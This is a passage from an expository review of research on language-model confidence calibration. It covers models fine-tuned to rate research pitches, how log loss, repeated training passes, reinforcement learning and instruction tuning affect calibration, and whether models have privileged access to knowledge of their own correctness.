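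Accuracy can fall quickly beyond the most confident tenth of labels. In management, the three models got 35 of their 36 most confident labels right. For the next 15% of pitches, they got 34 of 54 right, or 63%, only slightly above their overall accuracy. A management journal that wanted at least 90% accuracy could use these models for roughly a tenth of its submissions, while a psychology journal could use them for half.

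Selective prediction needs good discrimination but not good calibration. For example, Qwen3-4B got 11 of its 12 most confident management labels right despite an expected calibration error of 0.358.

The label can sometimes indicate which judgments are right about as well as the confidence can. In economics, Qwen3-30B labeled 82 pitches "fair" or "limited", and 77 of those labels were right. A user who accepted all 82, whatever their confidence, would have done about as well as one who accepted the 82 labels with the highest confidence. Accepting only "fair" and "limited" labels would not help an editor much in looking for the best ideas, because those are the lower two tiers.

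Agreement between models is another possible signal. In management, all four fine-tuned models, including GPT-4.1, gave the same label to 51 of the 120 pitches, and 36 of these labels, or 71%, were right. A single model was about as accurate on the more confident half of its labels. Gong and colleagues point out that the four models were right on all 14 pitches where they agreed and the true tier was "exceptional". The models may also have agreed on "exceptional" for pitches from lower tiers, so a unanimous label of "exceptional" wasn't necessarily right.

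### Shorter pitches, older records and written reasoning

The researchers also tested whether the management models' accuracy, though not their confidence, depended on the exact form of their training data. In one test, they replaced the full pitches with statements of 40 to 60 words that left out much of the theory, the method and the claimed contribution. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so the smaller model had relied heavily on the omitted material. The headline ECE also comes from GPT-4.1-nano, so that model's calibration might not hold for other formats either.

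To test the effect of time, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It got 46.7% right, compared with 58.3% for the version trained on recent articles. The older training set was also smaller, at 3,368 examples instead of 4,479, which may explain part of the difference. The model trained on it used the label "exceptional" about 50% too often. The researchers attribute this to rising standards at top journals and conclude that developers will have to retrain the models regularly to keep them calibrated.

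The management models transferred less well to the other seven fields. They averaged between 32.4% and 37.9% there, while models trained on the field itself averaged 65.3% at their best. Most of what the management models learned was therefore specific to management.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning before choosing a label. The reward was 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighboring one, if the reasoning and the label agreed. These models were 40.3% accurate, well below the 55.0% to 59.2% of the models that answered directly. The researchers suggest that this kind of judgment may be tacit and hard to break down into steps, but they tested only one such training setup.

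### Later results with the economics models

No independent group appears to have repeated the study, but one of its authors has applied two of the economics models to other papers. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) compared 912 economics papers written by AI with 41 written by people. The two models ranked the papers similarly but gave very different probabilities. For the human papers, GPT-4.1-nano gave "exceptional" a mean probability of 0.605, while the 30-billion-parameter model gave it 0.338.

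Nine of the 41 human papers (22%) came from the *American Economic Review*, a top-tier journal, and the rest came from a second-tier journal. Both averages were therefore too high for this mix of papers. GPT-4.1-nano's was much further off, although it had the lower ECE on the original economics test. The sample is small, but it shows that a good ECE on one set of papers does not guarantee a good ECE on another.

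Li (2026), in *Merit or networks?*, used both models together to score 6,208 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued between 2010 and 2015. This sample is closer to real use because its tiers were not balanced. Only 13% of the papers later appeared in one of the top five journals, and 31% had no match in any journal on Li's list.

Calibration at the top depends on what share of the papers labeled "exceptional" reached the top five journals. Li instead describes the scores as well calibrated there because 53% of the papers that reached those journals had the label. Li's figures imply that about 1,700 papers had the label and that about 26% of them reached those journals. On the balanced economics test, 64% of Qwen3-30B's "exceptional" labels were right. Even among the 63 highest-scoring papers, 57% reached the top five journals and 17.5% had no match.

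Much of this drop is expected because top papers make up 13% of the sample instead of 25%. The working papers also come from an unusually strong group of economists and are older than most of the training data. But an editor would face similar problems, and a confident label's accuracy on a balanced test would not reliably predict its accuracy on real submissions.

The later study also shows that a pitch leaves out much of what predicts publication in a leading journal. Li combined the idea score with measures of the authors' connections, their track record and how well they had carried out the research, plus a general-purpose model's rating. Together with controls for field, year and team size, these explained about 21% of the variation in whether a paper reached a leading journal. Li attributes about a sixth of the explained variation to the idea score and more than a third to execution.

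*FirstPass* (2026) gives some support to the wider claim that models can learn from editorial decisions. Its model, fine-tuned on peer-review exchanges from a range of sciences, predicted editorial decisions more accurately than the systems it was compared with.

### The inference to expertise

Gong and colleagues write, "A hallmark of expertise is knowing what one knows." Because their models are more confident when right, the researchers conclude that what the models learned has "the internal structure of genuine evaluative judgment rather than surface pattern matching". They also cite the results on pairs of pitches as support.

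In their view, this judgment belongs to a field as a whole. Individual reviewers disagree, but over many decades their journals sort articles consistently enough for a model to learn the pattern. Fine-tuning then recovers a standard that no single reviewer could put into words. The argument relies on the weak results of the experts and the frontier models, which suggest that neither experience nor general ability is enough.

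Gong and colleagues propose using the models to help journals fast-track or quickly reject the submissions that the models label with confidence, not to replace peer review.

They also acknowledge that the study covers only the social sciences, that a journal's tier is a proxy for a field's opinion rather than a measure of objective merit, and that the models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and established approaches. Calibrated confidence doesn't remove such a bias. A model could identify the ideas that journals undervalue and still give them a low label with high confidence, because that label is the correct answer on this test.

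Even a perfect judge of ideas could not score 100%. Good ideas sometimes end up in minor journals because the research was poorly done, and ordinary ones reach top journals through excellent methods and writing. The pitch contains little information about how well the research was done or written up. A confidence of 0.92 in the label "exceptional" is therefore an estimate of the chance that a top journal published the article, not that the idea is good.

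## Calibration as a result of the training objective

Gong and colleagues trained their models with log loss, which is lowest on average when the probability a model gives each label matches how often that label is correct. A model can therefore become calibrated simply because its training penalizes miscalibration. By the same reasoning, calibration should fail in some cases, such as after many passes over a small set of examples or after reinforcement learning.

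### Log loss as a proper scoring rule

Suppose a model chooses between two labels. On a certain kind of item it gives its first choice a probability of 0.9, but that choice is right only 70% of the time. When it is right, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. When it is wrong, the correct label had a probability of only 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.303. The average loss is

$$0.7\times0.105+0.3\times2.303\approx0.76$$

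If the model gave its first choice a probability of 0.7 instead, the average would be

$$0.7\times0.357+0.3\times1.204\approx0.61$$

No other probability does better. At 0.6 the average loss is 0.63, and at 0.8 it is 0.64.

Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 examples, and that choice is correct on 70 of them. Training moves the probability toward 0.7 without being given that figure. Each correct example raises the choice's score in proportion to the probability it lacked, 0.1, and each incorrect one lowers the score in proportion to the probability it had, 0.9. The increases add up to 70 × 0.1 = 7 and the decreases to 30 × 0.9 = 27, so the score falls. At a probability of 0.7, both add up to 21 and the score stays where it is.

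A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest on average when the model reports the true probabilities. The Brier score is one example. Counting errors is not one, because the model chooses the same label whether it gives that label a probability of 0.7 or 0.9, and so makes the same number of errors.

### Models that fall short of the lowest possible loss

A model that gave the true probabilities for every input would have the lowest possible log loss and perfect calibration, but real models don't get that far. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) asked what a model needs to be calibrated anyway. They considered adjustments that use only the model's output, such as replacing every 0.9 with 0.7. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

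They then proved an approximate version for models with two possible outcomes. A model is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs can lower its loss by much. An adjustment is simple if its size changes gradually as the output changes. For the squared loss used in the Brier score, the square of the calibration error is at most the reduction in loss that such adjustments could achieve. If they could lower the loss by no more than 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01. Calibration error here is a smooth variant of ECE that needs no bins. A similar result holds for log loss, with a slightly different measure of error.

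Błasiok and colleagues suggest that well-trained neural networks meet the condition, though the theorem doesn't show this. They reason that a deep network could make a simple adjustment with a few extra layers, so long training should already have found any that help. Logistic regression is less flexible. In one of their examples, two classes are equally common, and a number *x* is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the first class and between −1 and 3 for the second. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so it is badly calibrated even at the lowest log loss it can reach.

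A model can also have low loss relative to simple adjustments without having learned anything useful. Suppose the four journal tiers are equally common and the pitches contain no clue to the tier. A model then minimizes its loss by giving every label a probability of 0.25, for an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. On a large balanced test, a quarter of its labels are right, matching its confidence, so its ECE is 0. Its confidence gap is also 0 because its confidence never varies.

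A confidence gap can appear when the input helps predict the label, and using that information lowers the log loss. The hypothetical constant and graded models described earlier both had 70% accuracy and an ECE of 0, but only the graded one had a gap. Log loss, computed on whether each answer is right, is 0.61 for the constant model and 0.51 for the graded one. Training would therefore favor the graded model, whether its extra information came from the quality of an idea or from a topic that some journals prefer.

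### Repeated passes over the same examples

Calibration on new questions depends on the loss on new questions, but training lowers the loss on the training examples. This difference matters little in a single pass over a very large body of text, because nearly every example is new when the model reaches it. But a developer who fine-tunes on a few thousand examples may go through them several times, and the model can then memorize the labels.

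Suppose a model has memorized its training examples and gets all of them right, but still gets only 70% of new ones right. Continuing the two-label case, its average loss depends on its confidence as follows:

| Probability of the first choice | Loss on training examples | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.07 |

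Every increase in confidence lowers the training loss, and the loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the probabilities up. Accuracy on new examples need not change, because the model still makes the same choices, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would see no problem.

Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why the image classifiers that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested in 2017 were so overconfident. Those networks had memorized small datasets, whereas newer models train on so much data that lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new examples. A later paper, *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025), builds on their approach to bound the calibration error of models whose training penalizes large weights, a common way to limit memorization.

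*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes the same effect in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.5 billion tokens of text for 64 epochs. In such models, the loss on held-out text got worse early, while benchmark results usually took longer to decline. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option has the lowest loss, so it can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot. The researchers suggest that the repetition made the model overconfident about some passages.

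### Calibration of free-text answers

Pretraining applies log loss to tokens, so it is not obvious that it should calibrate a model's answers to open questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by self-consistency. They grouped 50 responses to each question by meaning and scored only the most common answer.

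They argue that pretraining can calibrate this confidence too. If a model has a confidence of 0.7 on some questions but gets only 60% of them right, it could lower its log loss by reducing the probability of every wording of its favored answer on those questions. But a language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to make this change from the first token on. It can do so only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer.

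Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such change would lower its loss. They have only partial proofs that pretraining finds the changes that are easy to learn, so this part of the argument relies on experiments. Their account predicts calibration in pretrained models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, which replaces log loss with another objective. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step through a hard problem, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working it out.

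The team ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, harder facts, school mathematics and competition mathematics, and every prompt included five worked examples. Nearly all the pretrained models, including those with less than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

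Pretrained models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of their samples gave other answers, which lowered their confidence. If 30 of 50 samples agree on the right answer, for example, the confidence is only 0.6. Part of this calibration error comes from scoring only the most common answer. Scoring each sample separately would give an accuracy of 60%, which matches the confidence.

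The researchers also tested the condition behind their argument. They added a small trainable component, called a LoRA adapter, to Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and trained it to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, which answers the model would give and how often. When the adapter predicted a model's answers well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the adapter only has to predict what the model will say.

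Another comparison covered three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained model and a version trained with SFT were both better calibrated than a version trained with SFT and then on preferences.

### Rewards for right answers

Suppose reinforcement learning gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take the two-label item again, where the first label is right 70% of the time. If the model outputs that label with probability *q* and the other label the rest of the time, its average reward is

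$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

The reward is 0.58 when *q* is 0.7, 0.66 when it is 0.9, and 0.70 when it is 1. The best policy is therefore always to give the first label, even though it will be wrong 30% of the time. This policy makes sense if the developer only wants right answers, but the probability no longer indicates how often the label is right.

Xie and colleagues compared SFT, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same data. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

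DPO has a log loss of its own, but it applies to a different probability. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, let *R* be the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of *w* over *l*. The loss for the pair is

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta\ln R)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and β is a constant that the developer sets. If people prefer the first label in 70% of pairs, the average loss is lowest when σ gives 0.7, which requires β ln *R* to be 0.85. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.05, so ln *R* would have to be about 17, and the odds of the first label would have to rise to about 23 million times their starting value. Training normally stops long before that, but it pushes the model's probabilities far beyond 0.7.

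### Three ways to train the same model

The experiment started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B. Each method trained it for 1,600 steps on examples from the training portions of the benchmarks used in the test. The results are averages over seven tasks:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
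| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but the only support for this in these averages is the drop in AUROC under DPO. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, and ECE fell under both methods. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. When confidence stays close to 1, each additional right answer reduces ECE even if the confidence doesn't improve. This explanation fits GRPO well, since accuracy rose by 0.024 and ECE fell by 0.028. Under DPO, the gain in accuracy accounts for about two thirds of the fall in ECE.

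The starting model's developer, Alibaba, had also trained it with GRPO. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can repair such a model's confidence and that more GRPO or DPO does not. It can't show how much either method would damage a well-calibrated model.

The difference is clearest on trivia. The researchers sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence, which they measured with a version of P(True). Five of the ten groups are enough to show the pattern, with accuracy first and mean confidence second:

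| Group | No further training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 17%, 0.00 | 5%, 0.12 | 14%, 0.00 |
| Third | 24%, 0.23 | 15%, 0.23 | 17%, 0.00 |
| Fifth | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.46 | 44%, 0.01 |
| Seventh | 74%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 | 79%, 1.00 |
| Highest | 94%, 1.00 | 98%, 0.94 | 96%, 1.00 |

Without SFT, the model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, while its accuracy rose gradually. After SFT, the two rose together. This mattered in a system the researchers built to look up documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. With the SFT model, the share increased from 2% to 84%, so a developer could choose almost any balance between the number of lookups and accuracy. Looking up documents for 58% of questions gave 95% of the possible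 gain in accuracy.

The SFT result on trivia and mathematics comes partly from direct practice at the judgment behind P(True), because the training data included right and wrong answers with the correct verdict on each. On the four classification tasks, which are closer to Gong and colleagues' setting, confidence is the probability of the chosen label. The model's average ECE on these tasks still fell from 0.165 to 0.022, and its AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.86. Training lasted only about one and a half passes over 35,000 examples, which left little opportunity for memorization.

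### Examples the model could already answer

SFT doesn't always produce good calibration, even though it uses log loss. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that calibration after SFT depends partly on what the model could do beforehand. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model each training question several times and used its answers to sort the questions into known and unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of science questions with different mixtures of the two.

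The more known questions the training set contained, the worse the model's calibration became. Replacing even a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it visibly worse. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy on new questions stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Discrimination was also better after training on unknown questions, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77.

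Wang and colleagues suggest that a model fits familiar examples quickly and then becomes overconfident about them. The way they selected the questions may also contribute to overconfidence. If a training set contains only questions the model can already answer, its first choice is right almost every time, and training with log loss makes it almost certain of its answers. That confidence would be well calibrated on the training set but too high on new questions, many of which the model gets wrong.

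Overconfidence was not limited to these artificial mixtures. The researchers also fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way on five multiple-choice datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 580 | 78.0% | 20.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 16.5% | 97.9% |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5% | 14.8% | 99.3% |
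| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 11.2% | 96.0% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 9.5% | 99.6% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the mean confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin. ECE was lower on the larger datasets. The two Winogrande sets have the same test questions, and with the larger set accuracy was 6.5 points higher and ECE 5.7 points lower. The larger set apparently reduced ECE by helping the model answer more questions correctly, without making it any less confident.

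Calibration was even worse on unfamiliar subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, the model had an ECE of 18.4% on business questions and 23.4% on psychology questions.

Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, so leaving them out is not a dependable remedy. Wang and colleagues had more success when they kept all the examples and changed the penalty for those the model had already mastered. One version used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct label slightly below 1. This reduced the ECE on OpenBookQA from 11.2% to 2.5%, while accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%.

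### Changes in ranking after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change which answers have the highest confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines this for translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, using six models and 12 confidence measures. The paper uses "calibration" for a measure of ranking, so its results on that measure are evidence about discrimination. An evaluator discards the least confident outputs first and checks how much the average quality of the rest improves. A score of 0 means this is no better than discarding at random, and 1 means the order is the best possible.

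After SFT, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. The decline was statistically significant in 43 cases and the improvement in 47. The researchers conclude that developers can't predict the direction of the change and need to retest their confidence measure after fine-tuning.

However, the nearly even split may partly reflect how the researchers scored the measures. Some of the 12 measures, such as the entropy of the token probabilities, are high when a model is unsure. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the results for average token probability and entropy changed by similar amounts in opposite directions. This would happen if the researchers had counted high entropy as high confidence, in which case many of the reported declines would be improvements. With average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four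 of the five declines were in mathematics.

Another result does not depend on this problem. Average token probabilities tended to rise with each pass over the training data, whether or not the outputs improved. Between the first pass and the end of training, confidence rose while quality fell for 51% of Llama 3.1's answers to reading questions, and the opposite happened for only 12%. One model was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. It answered correctly with a confidence of 0.39 before SFT and incorrectly with a confidence of 0.70 afterwards.

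The researchers think that fine-tuning raises the probability of any output, right or wrong, that resembles the training data. In reading comprehension and mathematics, they found small but significant correlations between confidence and similarity to the training examples.

### Instruction tuning and a model's own answers

Most people use models that have had instruction tuning, which typically combines SFT with training on rewards or preferences. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the researchers compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They also tested the tuned models with and without the chat format, which marks the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's. The table gives the ECE, computed over the probabilities of all four options:

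| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate but less well calibrated. The training accounted for most of the increase in ECE, and the chat format added a little. Because the developers combined several training methods, the comparison can't show which of them made calibration worse.

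The researchers then showed a model the same answer in either its own message or the user's, and asked how confident it was. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own message, by an average of 0.16 with P(True), 0.18 with a stated percentage and 0.27 with phrases such as "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. Since the answers were identical, the difference in confidence can't reflect how likely they were to be right.

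This suggests a simple way to reduce overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked, but some overconfidence remained. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the options were presented as the user's answers, and between 198% and 315% when they were presented as the model's.

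### A comparison of 41 models

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, reached a different conclusion about instruction tuning. They tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters on requests to a voice assistant. The model had to assign each request to one of 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. It wrote the category as free text, and the probability of that text served as its confidence. The study includes eight pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models:

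| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23% | 34% | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50% | 58% | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62% | 65% | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 62% | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 30% | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 44% | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 64% | 0.396 | 0.329 |
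| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65% | 62% | 0.171 | 0.249 |

Ganesh and colleagues found no general worsening of calibration from instruction tuning. Calibration became worse in five pairs and better in three, and the average ECE was 0.21 both before and after. With 500 requests and ten bins, sampling error alone would give a calibrated model with 62% accuracy an ECE of up to about 0.05. The small change in Llama 3.2 1B therefore means little, but the improvement in Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.173 to 0.066, is too large to dismiss as noise. Qwen's Brier score still got slightly worse, from 0.153 to 0.160, because its accuracy fell.

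Ganesh and colleagues warn that a low ECE doesn't mean a model is good at the task. Pythia 1.4B had the lowest ECE, 0.032, but it assigned only 3% of the requests correctly and had correspondingly low confidence.

### Why the results differ

The studies that measured ECE before and after training differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Change in training | Task | Source of confidence | Average ECE |
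|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | SFT on the tested tasks | Seven benchmarks | Label probability or P(True) | 0.163 to 0.034 |
| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* | Instruction tuning | Four-option questions | Probabilities of all four options | 0.062 to 0.220 |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Instruction tuning | 60 categories, free text | Probability of the written answer | 0.209 to 0.211 |

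Log loss should help calibration most when SFT uses the tested task, because the training examples and test questions come from the same source. General instruction tuning uses other examples and often other objectives, so its effect on calibration for a particular task is harder to predict.

The two studies of instruction tuning found almost the same average ECE in the tuned models. Their results differ mainly for the pretrained models, which were well calibrated on MMLU and poorly calibrated on the voice requests. The two averages are only roughly comparable, because one covers all four options and the other covers only the answer the model wrote.

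How confidence is measured may explain part of the difference. A pretrained model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same category, which makes the probability of any one wording too low. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in a consistent format, which could correct this underconfidence even while making the model more certain overall. The published ECE values don't show whether the pretrained Qwen2.5 models were underconfident, so this remains a guess. On MMLU, instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated with option probabilities, P(True), stated percentages and verbal phrases, but the comparison didn't include the probability of a free-text answer.

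The task probably matters too. Pretraining calibrates a model's predictions of how a text will continue. The next token is very likely to be a letter after a question with four lettered options and the word "Answer", but a pretrained model may assign probability to many continuations that are not answers after a list of 60 categories and an instruction to reply with the label only. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by including five worked examples in every prompt, whereas Ganesh and colleagues included none on this task.

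## Knowledge of oneself and knowledge of the question

A positive confidence gap shows that a model's confidence carries information about which of its answers are right, but it doesn't show where that information comes from. Suppose a model is confident and right about the capital of France, and unsure and wrong about the birthplace of a minor poet. Its confidence may only reflect that questions about minor poets are hard for any model. It may also reflect output consistency, which is how concentrated the model's probability is on one answer. The model might put nearly all its probability on "Paris" but spread it across several towns for the poet. Its confidence could also come from information about itself, such as whether it stored this fact, that an observer couldn't get from the question or the model's outputs.

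A confidence gap can come from knowing which questions are hard, from output consistency, or from privileged access, which is information that an observer lacks. Knowing which questions are hard doesn't help to tell apart two equally hard ones, and output consistency doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Only privileged access would make the gap self-knowledge in a strict sense.

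### A test for privileged access

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define a system as introspecting if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same or less computation. They give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

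Song and colleagues studied a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their judgments were no better than chance, and no better than those of other models that saw the same sentence.

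The same comparison works for confidence. If a model has privileged access to whether its answers are right, it should predict its own correctness better than an equally able model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard version, in which researchers train two models on the same data about one of them. The model predicting itself should then do better only if it has private information. The two need to be equally able because if the other model is stronger, it may know the right answers, and if it is weaker, it may predict badly for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

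A confidence gap involves only one model, so it can't show whether another model could predict that model's correct answers equally well. Gong and colleagues could have tested this by checking how well GPT-4.1-nano's probabilities predict which of Qwen3-30B's labels are right. If those probabilities predicted this as well as Qwen3-30B's own confidence does, the gap would not be evidence of privileged access.

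### Questions that are hard for every model

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence in its response from item difficulty, which is how hard a question is for a whole population of solvers. The two can be hard to separate in practice. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions on facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models replied yes or no, and on factual questions they largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

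The researchers then chose one or two typical models for each set of questions and asked them about each question 20 times. They compared a model's share of yes replies with the consensus, which is the average of one reply from every model. The table shows how well each predicted whether the typical model would be right:

| Question set | Model | AUROC, own replies | AUROC, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
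| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

In six of the seven comparisons, the average reply of all the models was a better guide to a model's errors than the model's own replies, and in the other the two were practically tied. On SQuAD, for example, Claude 3 Haiku's own replies would produce a positive confidence gap, but the average reply was a better guide to its errors.

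Moran and Whiting also looked at questions that one model said it could solve and another said it couldn't. If models knew their own strengths, the one that said yes should do better on those questions. The rank correlation was only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, and it disappeared when they compared models with similar overall accuracy. It persisted on MATH, but mainly between reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, so their reply reflected an attempt at the problem.

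A model may have more information than a yes-or-no reply can convey. A simple classifier that counted features of the model's written reasoning, including words such as "maybe" and "stuck", did better than the model's replies on three of the six sets. But an observer can read that text too, so this isn't privileged access.

A subject's fame is another clue that any model could use. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models 200 questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence had a rank correlation with fame of 0.305 across all the questions, but −0.005 among the obscure subjects. The pooled correlation came entirely from the difference between the two groups, just as a pooled confidence gap can come from the difference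 between easy and hard topics.

Among the obscure subjects, confidence still correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model had answered the question correctly in an earlier test. This accounts for about 2% of the variation in confidence. Jeripity Venkata interprets the correlation as weak but genuine access to what the model knows. However, some obscure facts may be easier than others for every model, and the study didn't check whether other models' knowledge predicted the ratings equally well. The models also gave their ratings after seeing a document with a wrong answer, so the ratings may partly reflect how much they trusted the document.

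Models differed in how closely their confidence followed fame. Across both groups, the confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking had a correlation of 0.384 with fame and 0.387 with actual knowledge. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.312 with fame and only 0.211 with knowledge. Much of a gap for GPT-4o on a mixture of famous and obscure subjects could therefore be due to fame.

### Predicting another model's errors

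Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested directly for privileged access. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers, since it gets 83.5% of the questions right and Llama gets 78.3%.

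To remove that advantage, they repeated the experiment with only the questions. Llama and Qwen were then about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness, and also Llama's. When predicting Llama's correctness, Llama was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%, so Llama gained nothing from predicting itself. But a predictor that always expected Llama to be right would also score about 78%. With accuracy this close to that baseline, the comparison could miss a difference in how well the two models rank the questions. The researchers found a similar pattern in other model families and without training.

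In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and tested it on Phi-3-mini, which was not one of them. The table gives the AUROC of three sources of confidence in Phi-3-mini's answers:

| Source of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini's own P(True) | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Phi-3-mini's record | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight other models' records | 0.876 |

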